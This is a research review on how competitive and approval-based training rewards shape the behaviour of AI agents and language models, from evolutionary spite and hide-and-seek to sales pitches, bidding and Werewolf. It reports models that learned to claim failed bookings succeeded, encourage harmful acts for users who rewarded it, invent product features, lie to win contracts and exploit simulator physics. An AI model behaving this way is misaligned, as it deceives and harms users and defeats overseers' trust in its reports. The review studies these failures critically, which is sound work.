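*On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences* (Possajennikov, 2000) showed that the only evolutionarily stable value in this game is α = κ/(2 − κ), where κ measures how one player's action affects the other's payoff. Each firm hurts the other by producing more, and κ is −1, so the stable value is −1/3. If the players' actions benefited each other, κ would be positive and some altruism would be stable.

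Spite survives even when selection ignores the other player's payoff, because a reputation for spite changes how others behave. If a firm with α = −1 faces a selfish one, the spiteful firm makes 6 units and earns 18, while the selfish firm makes 3 and earns 9. The selfish firm cuts its output because it knows its rival will produce heavily regardless. This leaves the spiteful firm better off than if it had been selfish, when it would have earned 16. But when two such spiteful firms meet, neither earns anything, so selection favours milder spite.

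This advantage depends on the other player knowing about the spite. If players do not know each other's preferences, only selfish preferences are stable, according to Possajennikov's working paper *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that other-regarding preferences are also no longer the only stable ones if players can commit to a fixed action instead of responding to what the other player wants.

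Penalising complicated strategies changes the result again. In a single game, working out the best response incurs a larger penalty than always taking the same action, so the only stable strategy is to always play the ordinary Nash equilibrium action. In numerical experiments with several games, however, populations evolved towards altruistic or spiteful preferences if the penalty for each game-specific rule was large enough, because a single preference could replace many rules. A general-purpose language model resembles this case more than a network trained on one game does, but the result still assumes that other agents can recognise its preferences.

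Selection can also favour altruism within a group combined with spite towards its rivals. In *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, Konrad and Morath (2011) derived this combination using Schaffer's concept of stability. Agents rewarded as a team for beating another team might therefore help their teammates and harm their opponents.

### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

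Agents can also learn to harm one another under absolute reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues showed this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) with a gridworld game called Gathering. Two agents collected apples for 1 point each and could fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice left the game for a while, but the hits themselves did not change either agent's score.

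The agents fired more often when apples were scarce. Aiming the beam takes time an agent could spend collecting, but once the rival has gone, the shooter can take all the apples. If there are plenty for both, shooting wastes time. The shooter gains from the harm, so this is not spite in the biological sense.

The experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent, but kept the reward rule the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the environment, not relative reward. Aggression in competitively trained agents is therefore weak evidence about the effect of relative reward, since the same agents might have become aggressive over any scarce resource.

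### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied direct competition between teams in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

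Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. Seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach. Later, seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, a strategy called box surfing. Hiders countered by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. Each new strategy made the other team's less successful and put pressure on that team to adapt, although the reward did not include any term for using boxes or ramps.

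Box surfing exploited the physics of the simulator. An agent could move itself whether or not it was standing on the floor, so it could stand on a box and carry the box along with it. In other versions of the environment, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena through its outer walls, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. Competition put the agents under strong pressure to find any weakness in the simulator that helped them win. These tricks were not goal misgeneralisation, because they earned the training reward in the training environment.

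Hide-and-seek cannot show whether relative reward makes agents more harmful than absolute reward, because each team's score is the negative of the other's. Subtracting the opponent's score therefore only doubles the reward.

### Competitive drone racing

Competition can also produce skills that work outside a simulator. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two small drones to race each other in simulation and then flew them in the real world. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while leading and 5 while trailing. Completing a lap earned 50 points for a leading drone and none for a trailing one. The reward also discouraged abrupt manoeuvres and crashes.

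This reward depends only partly on how a drone is doing relative to its rivals. A trailing drone still earns points for passing gates, and a leader earns nothing extra for extending its lead. Hindering a rival increases a drone's reward only if it helps that drone take or keep the lead.

In simulated races on two track layouts, each with and without obstacles, the competitively trained drone won an average of 91 per cent of races against drones trained in other ways. Each pairing ran 50 races per track. One opponent, a control trained alone with the same reward formula, never completed a three-lap run on the harder track with obstacles. On the easier track without obstacles, the competitively trained drone beat it in only 62 per cent of races.

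The control shows the effect of adding a rival, but not how much of that effect comes from rewarding the drone for being ahead. A drone flying alone presumably always counts as leading, so the bonus for being ahead doesn't affect what it learns. Adding a rival gives the drone both a moving opponent to react to and an incentive to beat that opponent. To separate these effects, the experimenters would have to train another pair of drones that raced together but earned the same points whichever was ahead.

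Head-to-head races also favour a drone that has flown with others before. Winning them does not prove general skill. Adversarial opponents, for example, can beat strong Go programs by exploiting particular weaknesses. In Pasumarti and colleagues' real flights without obstacles, the competitively trained drone crashed less often than a drone trained alone to make steady progress towards the next gate, and its average speed was closer to its simulated speed. However, each pairing had only three real-world races. The competitively trained drone drew all three against a competitor trained with a different reward after crashes, including two when it had a clear lead.

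Competition also produced strategic behaviour. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its pursuer outwards, and the pursuer hit the gate's frame. The reward penalised a drone for its own collisions but not for causing a rival's. Pasumarti and colleagues call this a learned blocking manoeuvre but did not report how often such collisions happened or whether a drone would accept a loss to cause one. They also found that the drone flew more slowly after its opponent had crashed, averaging 5.3 metres per second instead of 5.9, which suggests that it took fewer risks once it had no competitor.

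The training curves came from three runs with different random seeds. All three produced competitive policies, so the gain in racing skill did not depend on one lucky run. The evidence of harm is much weaker because it comes from a description of a single manoeuvre.

### Changing only the reward

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes experiments with a two-player paddle game. A player always lost a point for missing the ball, while the experimenters varied the reward for scoring against its rival, ρ, from +1 to −1.

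If a player's own result is minus the number of balls it misses, then ρ = 0 gives absolute reward and ρ = 1 gives the player's own result minus its rival's. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever either misses, so both benefit from keeping the ball in play.

Reducing ρ, the reward for scoring, from 1 to 0.5 did not change how often the paddles touched the ball per point. But the agents hit the ball against the walls significantly less often at 0.5, and they took longer to restart play as the reward for scoring became smaller. Relative reward therefore affected how the agents played, but these results are weak evidence about spite, because making an opponent miss is the normal aim of the game and carries no fixed penalty.

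*Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) made a similar comparison with language models. The main experiment trained two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on difficult mathematics problems. One drafted a solution, and the other read a summary that left out the final answer before solving the same problem. The two swapped roles at every training step, and GRPO updated both.

The drafter's reward depended only on its own answer. For the second model, the challenger, Beliaev tested three rewards, which can be written as follows, where b is 1 if the challenger is right, a is 1 if the drafter is right, and each is otherwise 0:

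| Reward for the challenger, apart from formatting | Formula | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2b | 46% |
| Own result minus rival's, added to the cooperative reward | 2b + (b − a) | 49% |
| Bonus for succeeding where the rival failed | 2b + b(1 − a) | 61% |

The second row adds a relative reward to an absolute one and keeps the rest of the setup unchanged. The addition made little difference because the drafter finished before the challenger began, so nothing the challenger wrote could change *a*. This corresponds to setting the harm to zero in the spite calculation. The three-point increase is also well within the sampling error for a test of 300 problems.

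The bonus in the third row produced a much larger gain, but competition may not be the reason. Problems and drafts that led the rival to fail were harder on average, so the bonus gave more weight to success in difficult cases. Beliaev acknowledges this explanation and says the experiments cannot distinguish it from an effect of competition. A larger reward for solving hard problems could have a similar effect without requiring agents to beat each other.

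Every accuracy figure comes from a single training run, so the differences could partly reflect variation between runs. The models worked in sequence during testing, and Beliaev used the test problems to choose the better of the two possible orders. On programming tasks with a larger Qwen model, the result was 34 per cent with the competitive bonus and 29 per cent with cooperation, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

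The study measured accuracy and length but not deception or sabotage, and its design gave the models little reason for either. A drafter earned nothing by misleading the challenger, and the challenger could not interfere with the drafter. This suggests that letting agents respond to their rivals' finished work, but not affect it, is one way to make competition less risky. The study does not show what would happen if agents could affect their rivals' work.

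### Competitive prompts

Language models can become more hostile without further training if their instructions describe a competition. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), groups of models discussed a task over several rounds, either in an ordinary debate or under a prompt that described the discussion as a zero-sum game with only one winner and said the loser would be removed from the platform. The competitive prompt also said that completing the task came first.

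A language model scored the messages for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own proposals and personal attacks. The table gives the combined score for groups of four models, together with accuracy on factual questions and factuality on the two open-ended tasks:

| Task | Hostility and exaggeration, ordinary to competitive | Accuracy or factuality, ordinary to competitive |
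|---|---|---|
| Factual search questions | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.20 |
| Open-ended research questions | 0.25 to 1.15 | 0.28 to 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 to 1.18 | 0.50 to 0.26 |

The increase was much larger on tasks without a single correct answer. Most of it came from exaggeration and inflammatory language, and personal attacks were less common. The models therefore competed more by promoting themselves than by harming their rivals. But when they voted on the worst proposal, they increasingly gave opponents bad reviews to protect themselves as the rounds went on.

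Ma and colleagues also tested groups of ten, which had lower combined scores than groups of four on all three tasks. On persuasive essays, for example, the score was 0.92 instead of 1.18. According to the spite calculation, an agent has less reason to attack any one rival in a larger group, but the calculation's averaging over rivals does not apply here because the prompt promised victory to a single winner. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of group size, because the larger groups included six additional models, some of which were relatively restrained.

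The prompt combined zero-sum language, a single winner and the threat of removal, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed the models' behaviour. A version that removed every agent below a fixed standard, instead of all but the best, would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of the threat.

The judge's criteria mattered too. When a judge gave feedback after each round on qualities such as correctness and clarity, the score on persuasive essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71 under the same competitive prompt. A judge that favoured particular agents regardless of their answers encouraged flattery instead. The experiment involved no training, and whether training would have reinforced the hostility depends on whether the hostile messages won.

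## Rewarding agents for persuading an audience that cannot check the facts

In sales, politics and social media, the audience picks the winner, usually before it can find out whether a message is true. A shopper comparing two descriptions of a watch case can tell which sounds better, but not whether the case is made of silicone. If the seller trains a language model on shoppers' choices, the training rewards an invented detail as much as a real one, as long as shoppers don't notice that it is invented.

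### Why undetected falsehoods spread

The shopper rewards the benefit they expect from the product:

expected benefit = actual benefit + (expected benefit − actual benefit)

A model can raise the first term by recommending a better product, or raise the term in brackets by making the shopper too optimistic, and the reward is the same either way. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference between foresight and hindsight feedback. Foresight feedback depends on what a person believes after talking to the model, so the model can improve its score by changing those beliefs, whereas hindsight feedback depends on what happens after the person acts.

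How fast falsehoods spread also depends on how often the model already produces them. Suppose training compares pairs of messages and keeps the preferred one. If a fraction p of the model's messages contain a false claim, and such a message beats one without a false claim with probability w, the fraction among the messages kept is:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

If false claims make no difference to the audience, w is 0.5 and the fraction stays the same. If 1 per cent of messages contain a false claim and those messages always win, the fraction rises to just under 2 per cent. One round of choosing between two messages can at most double the frequency of a rare behaviour in the training data. But if the model reproduces that fraction and the process repeats, 72 per cent of its messages will contain a false claim after seven rounds.

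### Training on simulated users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to cast doubt on whether the user should travel, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

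In another task, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds, although its developer had trained it to be safe.

A variation on this task comes closest to isolating the selection pressure. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only when talking to them. This suggests that the behaviour came from what each group rewarded, since a general side effect of fine-tuning would have affected conversations with everyone.

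The experimenters decided in advance what the simulated users would like, so their results show how training responds to exploitable feedback, not how common such feedback is. Problematic behaviour also increased when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Later work found a similar effect in a simulated shop. Liang and colleagues gave a model information about three products that the user could not see, and trained it on ratings made at the end of the conversation. A language model played the user and gave the ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then measured how often a trained version of Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted:

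| What the model knew about the product | Claimed it had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Its status was unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model usually made the claim regardless of the information it had. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify the facts but had become less likely to report them.

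### One round of selection for sales, votes and likes

El and Zou studied a single round of selection in three tasks. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and 1,024 for testing. Each model wrote two messages for each text, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them 20 times, playing a different person each time and judging only the messages.

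Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people had thought of the two messages. Their comments can show which parts of a message were persuasive, which a choice between whole messages does not.

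After training, each model competed against its untrained version. The table shows how far its win rate exceeded 50 per cent, in percentage points:

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

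GPT-4o then judged what percentage of messages had each of several problems. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91, 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28, 2.41, 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69, 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02, 24.45, 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70, 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08, 6.41, 6.41 |
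| Disinformation on social media | 1.66, 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78, 6.64, 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.60, 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98, 1.24, 1.37 |

The percentage rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training even though the audience liked them more.

The study's abstract makes gains and harms look more closely linked than they are. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning of Llama and the second from text feedback. In the rejection fine-tuning experiment, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent of pitches. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social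 media figures can be compared because they all come from Qwen with text feedback.

The measured harms cannot explain most of the extra approval in sales. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above even, but misrepresentation had increased by only 0.13 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the win rate would have risen by only 0.13 points. Unless the judge missed many false claims, the audience was mostly responding to something else, perhaps a livelier style, and misrepresentation may have increased because it is correlated with that trait. Populist language could have contributed more to election wins, since Qwen's use of it rose by 3.3 points while its win rate rose by 2.4.

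The harms also did not always increase with approval. Rejection fine-tuning of Qwen produced the largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation but hardly changed its win rate. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but they describe no control trained on randomly chosen messages, so part of each increase may come from training a model further on its own writing.

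Qwen's disinformation on social media also more than doubled with rejection fine-tuning, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 41. Choosing between two messages can by itself at most double a behaviour's frequency in the training data, but with counts this small, the excess over a doubling may be chance.

A second set of experiments gives some idea of how much these rates vary even without training. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, and measured the untrained models again. Untrained Llama's rate of disinformation on social media was 7.78 per cent the first time and 5.86 per cent the second. This difference of 1.9 points is almost as large as the apparent improvement from training Llama with text feedback.

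Populist language and sales misrepresentation increased in both models, with both training methods and both audiences. The other results were less consistent. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average, encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, and social media disinformation fell in three of four cases.

The judge's questions also limit what the percentages mean. The judge counted a message as disinformation if it made a quantitative claim that was missing from the source, even a correct one, but ignored false statements that weren't quantitative. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which can appear in an honest campaign. For sales, it checked whether a pitch recommended or excused unfair or deceptive business practices, not whether the pitch contradicted the product description.

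### Simulated and real audiences

Many of the simulated people in the first experiments were unlike typical shoppers, because their biographies came from a dataset that includes fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. To test whether real people had the same preferences, El and Zou showed paid participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its 55.9 per cent win rate with the simulated audience.

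The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, though each product accounted for about 19 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. The test also covered only one model in one task. It supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not show that false claims persuaded them.

Other studies give reasons to expect simulated and real audiences to differ. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used records of randomised headline tests on the news site Upworthy. When they asked an untuned version of Qwen3-8B which of two headlines it would click, its answer matched readers' behaviour in 53.7 per cent of 2,892 pairs, barely better than chance. It tended to choose headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing reduced clicks among readers. After fine-tuning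 on click records, the model was right 86.5 per cent of the time.

Readers also click on a headline before they can check the article, so a more accurate simulation of clicks might more reliably reward the clickbait that readers say they dislike, and would not necessarily reward honesty.

Simulated users may also be too agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to but less sycophantic than simulated users. An agreeable simulated user may reward a claim that a real person would question, so the amount of deception that emerges with a simulated audience is a poor estimate of how much would emerge with a real one.

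### Revising a strategy in the Bidding Arena

An agent can adapt to an uninformed customer without its parameters changing. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models and 50 scenarios in the Bidding Arena, where two agents compete for a contract. Each agent has a private profile listing its real abilities and costs. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer needs at least 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions.

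GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. The first of the three criteria in its instructions is whether a bidder has explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so an honest bidder starts at a disadvantage in a scenario like this one. A second copy of GPT-4o audits the bidders by comparing each statement with the bidder's private profile and counting the false claims.

After a session, one of the two bidders learned whether it had won, reflected on the reasons and rewrote its instructions. The table shows results before and after this revision, when the original instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception:

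| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |

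Every model made false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions before any revision, and revision raised that rate by the equivalent of two to four of the 50 scenarios. Revision therefore mostly strengthened an existing disposition to make false claims, although Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

The experiment did not test evolutionary stability either. Such a test would put a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and see whether honesty spread. In the Bidding Arena, one agent revised its instructions once while its opponent stayed the same, and neither was copied. The results are evidence of rapid adaptation to an incentive. On the path without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its written reflections in 80 per cent of turns, whereas the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market never learned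 what the market rewarded.

The win rates are hard to interpret. The study's appendix defines win rate as the share of sessions in which the client chose the agent. Because the client has to name one of the two bidders, their win rates should add up to 100 per cent. They do in debates over several turns, but when each bidder submits a single proposal, no model's win rates as first and second bidder add up to more than 16 per cent.

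The table's figures before revision are identical to the first bidder's results in the single-proposal sessions, while the revision procedure uses five-turn sessions. If each session has only one turn, the percentage of sessions with a false claim should equal the percentage of turns with one, but GPT-5's figures are 94 per cent of sessions and 64 per cent of turns. Part of the apparent jump in win rates may therefore come from a difference in format or counting.

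Ying and colleagues also compared unguided revision with two guided versions. In the honesty-guided version, they told the agent not to lie because being caught would ruin its reputation, and in the deception-guided version, they told it to win at all costs. They used three models and ten scenarios, and the original instructions permitted deception.

With honesty guidance, Gemini won every session, and the proportion of turns with a false claim fell to about 40 per cent. However, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as greater rhetorical effort, but they counted false claims. The comparison is between two kinds of deceptive bidder, so it shows little about how well an honest bidder would do.

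The same problem affects the results on unseen scenarios. The experimenters tested instructions revised in one scenario on nine others. Agents with unrevised instructions won between 11 and 22 per cent of the contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after deception-guided revision, and Qwen won six after honesty-guided revision. If each scenario counts once, a difference of three would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. All the scenarios also share the same type of client and the same incentive to exaggerate, so transferring between them is a much smaller step than transferring to another kind of task.

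Because GPT-4o played the client, the agents may also have learned what persuades that particular model. Two human experts agreed with its choice of winner in 96 per cent of a sample of 50 sessions, which makes it less likely that its preferences are unusual. But the experts judged the same proposals and conversations by the same criteria, so their agreement does not show how a client who asked for references or proof would choose.

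### Fact-checking, reputation and liability

Selection can change considerably if the chooser learns the truth before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants with the same algorithm. For one version, the simulated buyer rated the conversation immediately after deciding what to buy. For the other, the buyer first learned whether the product met their requirements. The experimenters then assigned 200 people to use one version or the other:

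| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit was 0 if the participant bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that did not meet their requirement. If they bought a suitable product, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

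The two assistants' training differed only in what the buyer knew when giving the rating, so comparing them gives much better evidence about uninformed choice than comparing one with an untrained model. Participants were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first (first row), so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest one.

A buyer in this shop can quickly and clearly see whether a television has the promised resolution. But a voter may wait years to find out whether a campaign promise was realistic, and a reader may never learn that a casualty figure was wrong, in which case later feedback can't help.

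Checking messages during training has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations that it classified as harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which also avoided bad feedback and which the filter did not catch.

Fact-checking could have a similar effect if it checks only whether statements are literally true. Liang and colleagues found that training for immediate satisfaction made paltering, or using true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. For example, a financial adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks, and a checker who examined each statement separately would find nothing wrong.

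A penalty removes the incentive for a false claim only if it is large enough and detection is likely enough:

penalty × probability of detection > gain from the false claim

Suppose a false claim raises the chance of making a sale from 50 to 60 per cent, and the seller earns $20 per sale. The claim earns the seller an extra $2 on average, so a $100 fine makes it unprofitable only if the chance of detection is above 2 per cent. Fines favoured accurate agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, but the experimenters caught every error because they knew the right answer to every problem. Catching every error is rarely possible with persuasive messages.

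Reputation could act as such a penalty if dishonest sellers lost future customers. The Bidding Arena does not test this, because its instructions warned bidders about reputation but no bidder lost later contracts after the auditor caught it lying. The shopping experiment suggests that the timing of reviews would matter. Reviews based on customers' immediate satisfaction could reward the same false claims as a single sale does, while reviews written after customers had used the product would be more likely to reward honesty.

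Legal liability also has to affect whoever controls the selection. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, but fining a company does not affect a model's training unless the company includes the fine in the reward, filters the training data or replaces the model. None of these experiments tested whether companies would do so.

A model provider can also refuse to carry out the training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, but allowed them to train the same model to win sales and attract likes.

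## Training agents in games with hidden roles

In El and Zou's experiments, the audience could not check claims and lost nothing by believing false ones. In a hidden-role game, players who believe the wrong person may lose, and some have evidence of their own. Training in these games therefore rewards some agents for deceiving and others for detecting it.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Werewolf in which two werewolves, who know each other's roles, face four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill, and a villager called the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Each day every living player speaks once, and the group executes whoever gets the most votes. The villagers win by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least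 half of the surviving players.

Teammates win or lose together, and the game is zero-sum between teams. A werewolf gains from any statement that turns votes towards a villager. The villagers gain by spotting such statements, sharing what they know and voting together. But they also have reason to hide information, because the werewolves hear the whole discussion and may kill a Seer who announces a discovery.

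### Why a win says little about any one statement

The rules determine the winner, so these games need no judge to supply the reward. But the result comes after many statements and votes by several players. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) points out that a player can vote for the right suspect and still lose, or vote for the wrong one and win because enough others chose correctly.

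Suppose a certain kind of statement raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. Distinguishing this effect from luck at the usual standard would take about 800 games with the statement and 800 without it. If the statement also raises the chance that the next vote goes the right way from 50 to 70 per cent, detecting that effect would take fewer than 50 votes of each kind. A reward based on the next vote therefore carries much more information about the statement than a reward based on the game's result.

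GRPO, as He and colleagues apply it, gives every statement the model makes in a game the same advantage. If the model wins six of eight games from the same starting position, each statement in the six wins gets about 0.58, and each statement in the two losses gets about −1.73. Training therefore makes a foolish accusation in a won game more likely, along with the vote that won the game.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran into a problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to play every seat in Werewolf. One team always wins, however badly both play, so a win can reinforce statements that merely repeat the game's instructions or mix several languages. The researchers therefore started from a model that had imitated human experts, used GPT-5 to withhold credit from poor statements, and stopped training when too many statements failed this check. Training easily failed without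 these measures.

With them, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Werewolves that survived to the end concealed their identity in 59 per cent of interactions, compared with 35 per cent for those eliminated earlier. This suggests that concealment helps a werewolf survive, but it does not show that training increased concealment, because the comparison is between surviving and eliminated werewolves, not between the model before and after training.

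### How untrained models deceive

Models deceive in these games even without being trained on them. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2. Crewmates in the game carry out tasks while impostors try to kill them. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the group discusses its suspicions and votes on whom to eject.

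Of the statements that a language model classified as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads while being technically true. Another 2.2 per cent were falsehoods, 0.7 per cent were concealment, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify. None of these types significantly predicted who won.

Equivocation became more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so agents have more opportunities to speak. The classifier matched human labels on 86 per cent of 50 sampled statements. However, the two human coders agreed with each other on only 73 per cent, and it is hard to tell a vague impostor from an innocent player who saw nothing.

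If vagueness doesn't affect who wins, a win-or-loss reward puts little pressure on agents to become more or less vague. However, the study cannot rule out that vagueness helps impostors, because they may be vaguest when they are already under suspicion, which would hide any benefit.

Even without training on the game, such agents may be about as hard to catch as people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) asked GPT-4-Turbo to find the two mafia members in transcripts of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. It named at least one of them in 52 per cent of transcripts from games between GPT-4o agents and 59 per cent of those from human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the transcripts came from only 35 model games and 28 human ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

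### Training on wins and losses

He et al. tested what Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters can learn from a win-or-loss reward. The models were first fine-tuned to imitate turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained played as one player, with frozen copies of the supervised model as its teammates. Their opponent was Gemma-3-27B, which was much stronger than the untrained 4B model. Training ran for 180 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 36 starting positions, for a total of about 52,000 games. The reward depended only on the result, apart from a penalty for output that the game could not read.

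The models trained on Werewolf and two other games. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different secret word from the other four. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess. He and colleagues held out three more games for testing:

- Spyfall, in which a spy does not know the location that the other players share
- Chameleon, in which one player does not know the secret word and can still win after being caught by guessing it
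- Resistance, in which two spies try to make missions fail without being identified

In the tests, the model controlled a whole team and played each side of each game 60 times against Gemma. Each row shows the win rate before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement fine-tuning:

| Model size | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 29%, 49%, 81% | 20%, 33%, 37% |
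| 4B | 33%, 57%, 81% | 39%, 40%, 54% |
| 32B | 42%, 61%, 82% | 46%, 48%, 56% |

After reinforcement fine-tuning, model size made almost no difference to performance on the trained games. On the held-out games, the gains over the supervised models were about 4, 15 and 7 percentage points, so they did not grow steadily with size.

The 15-point gain is also an optimistic estimate, because He and colleagues report the main 4B run at the checkpoint that did best on the held-out games. A rerun again won 81 per cent of the trained games, but its win rate on the held-out games fell from 51 per cent after 60 updates to 38 per cent after 180, slightly below the supervised model. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, averaged 75 per cent on the trained games and 46 per cent on the held-out ones. A gain of about six points on held-out games is therefore more typical.

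No run used randomly assigned rewards as a control, but random drift could hardly have produced such large gains on the trained games in every run, so the models learned to win these games from the reward. It is less certain how much they learned about hidden-role games in general. In a tournament of 17 competitive games, ratings rose at all three model sizes, mainly because of better results in hidden-role games. The 1.7B and 32B models also improved at bargaining, but no model changed significantly in bluffing games or in simple games defined by a payoff table.

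### Which seats the model controls

He and colleagues also tried letting the 4B model control a whole team during training, or both teams in self-play. All three methods raised the win rate on the trained games to about 68 per cent within 60 updates. The self-play model never faced Gemma during that training, so learning to exploit Gemma in particular cannot explain all of the early improvement.

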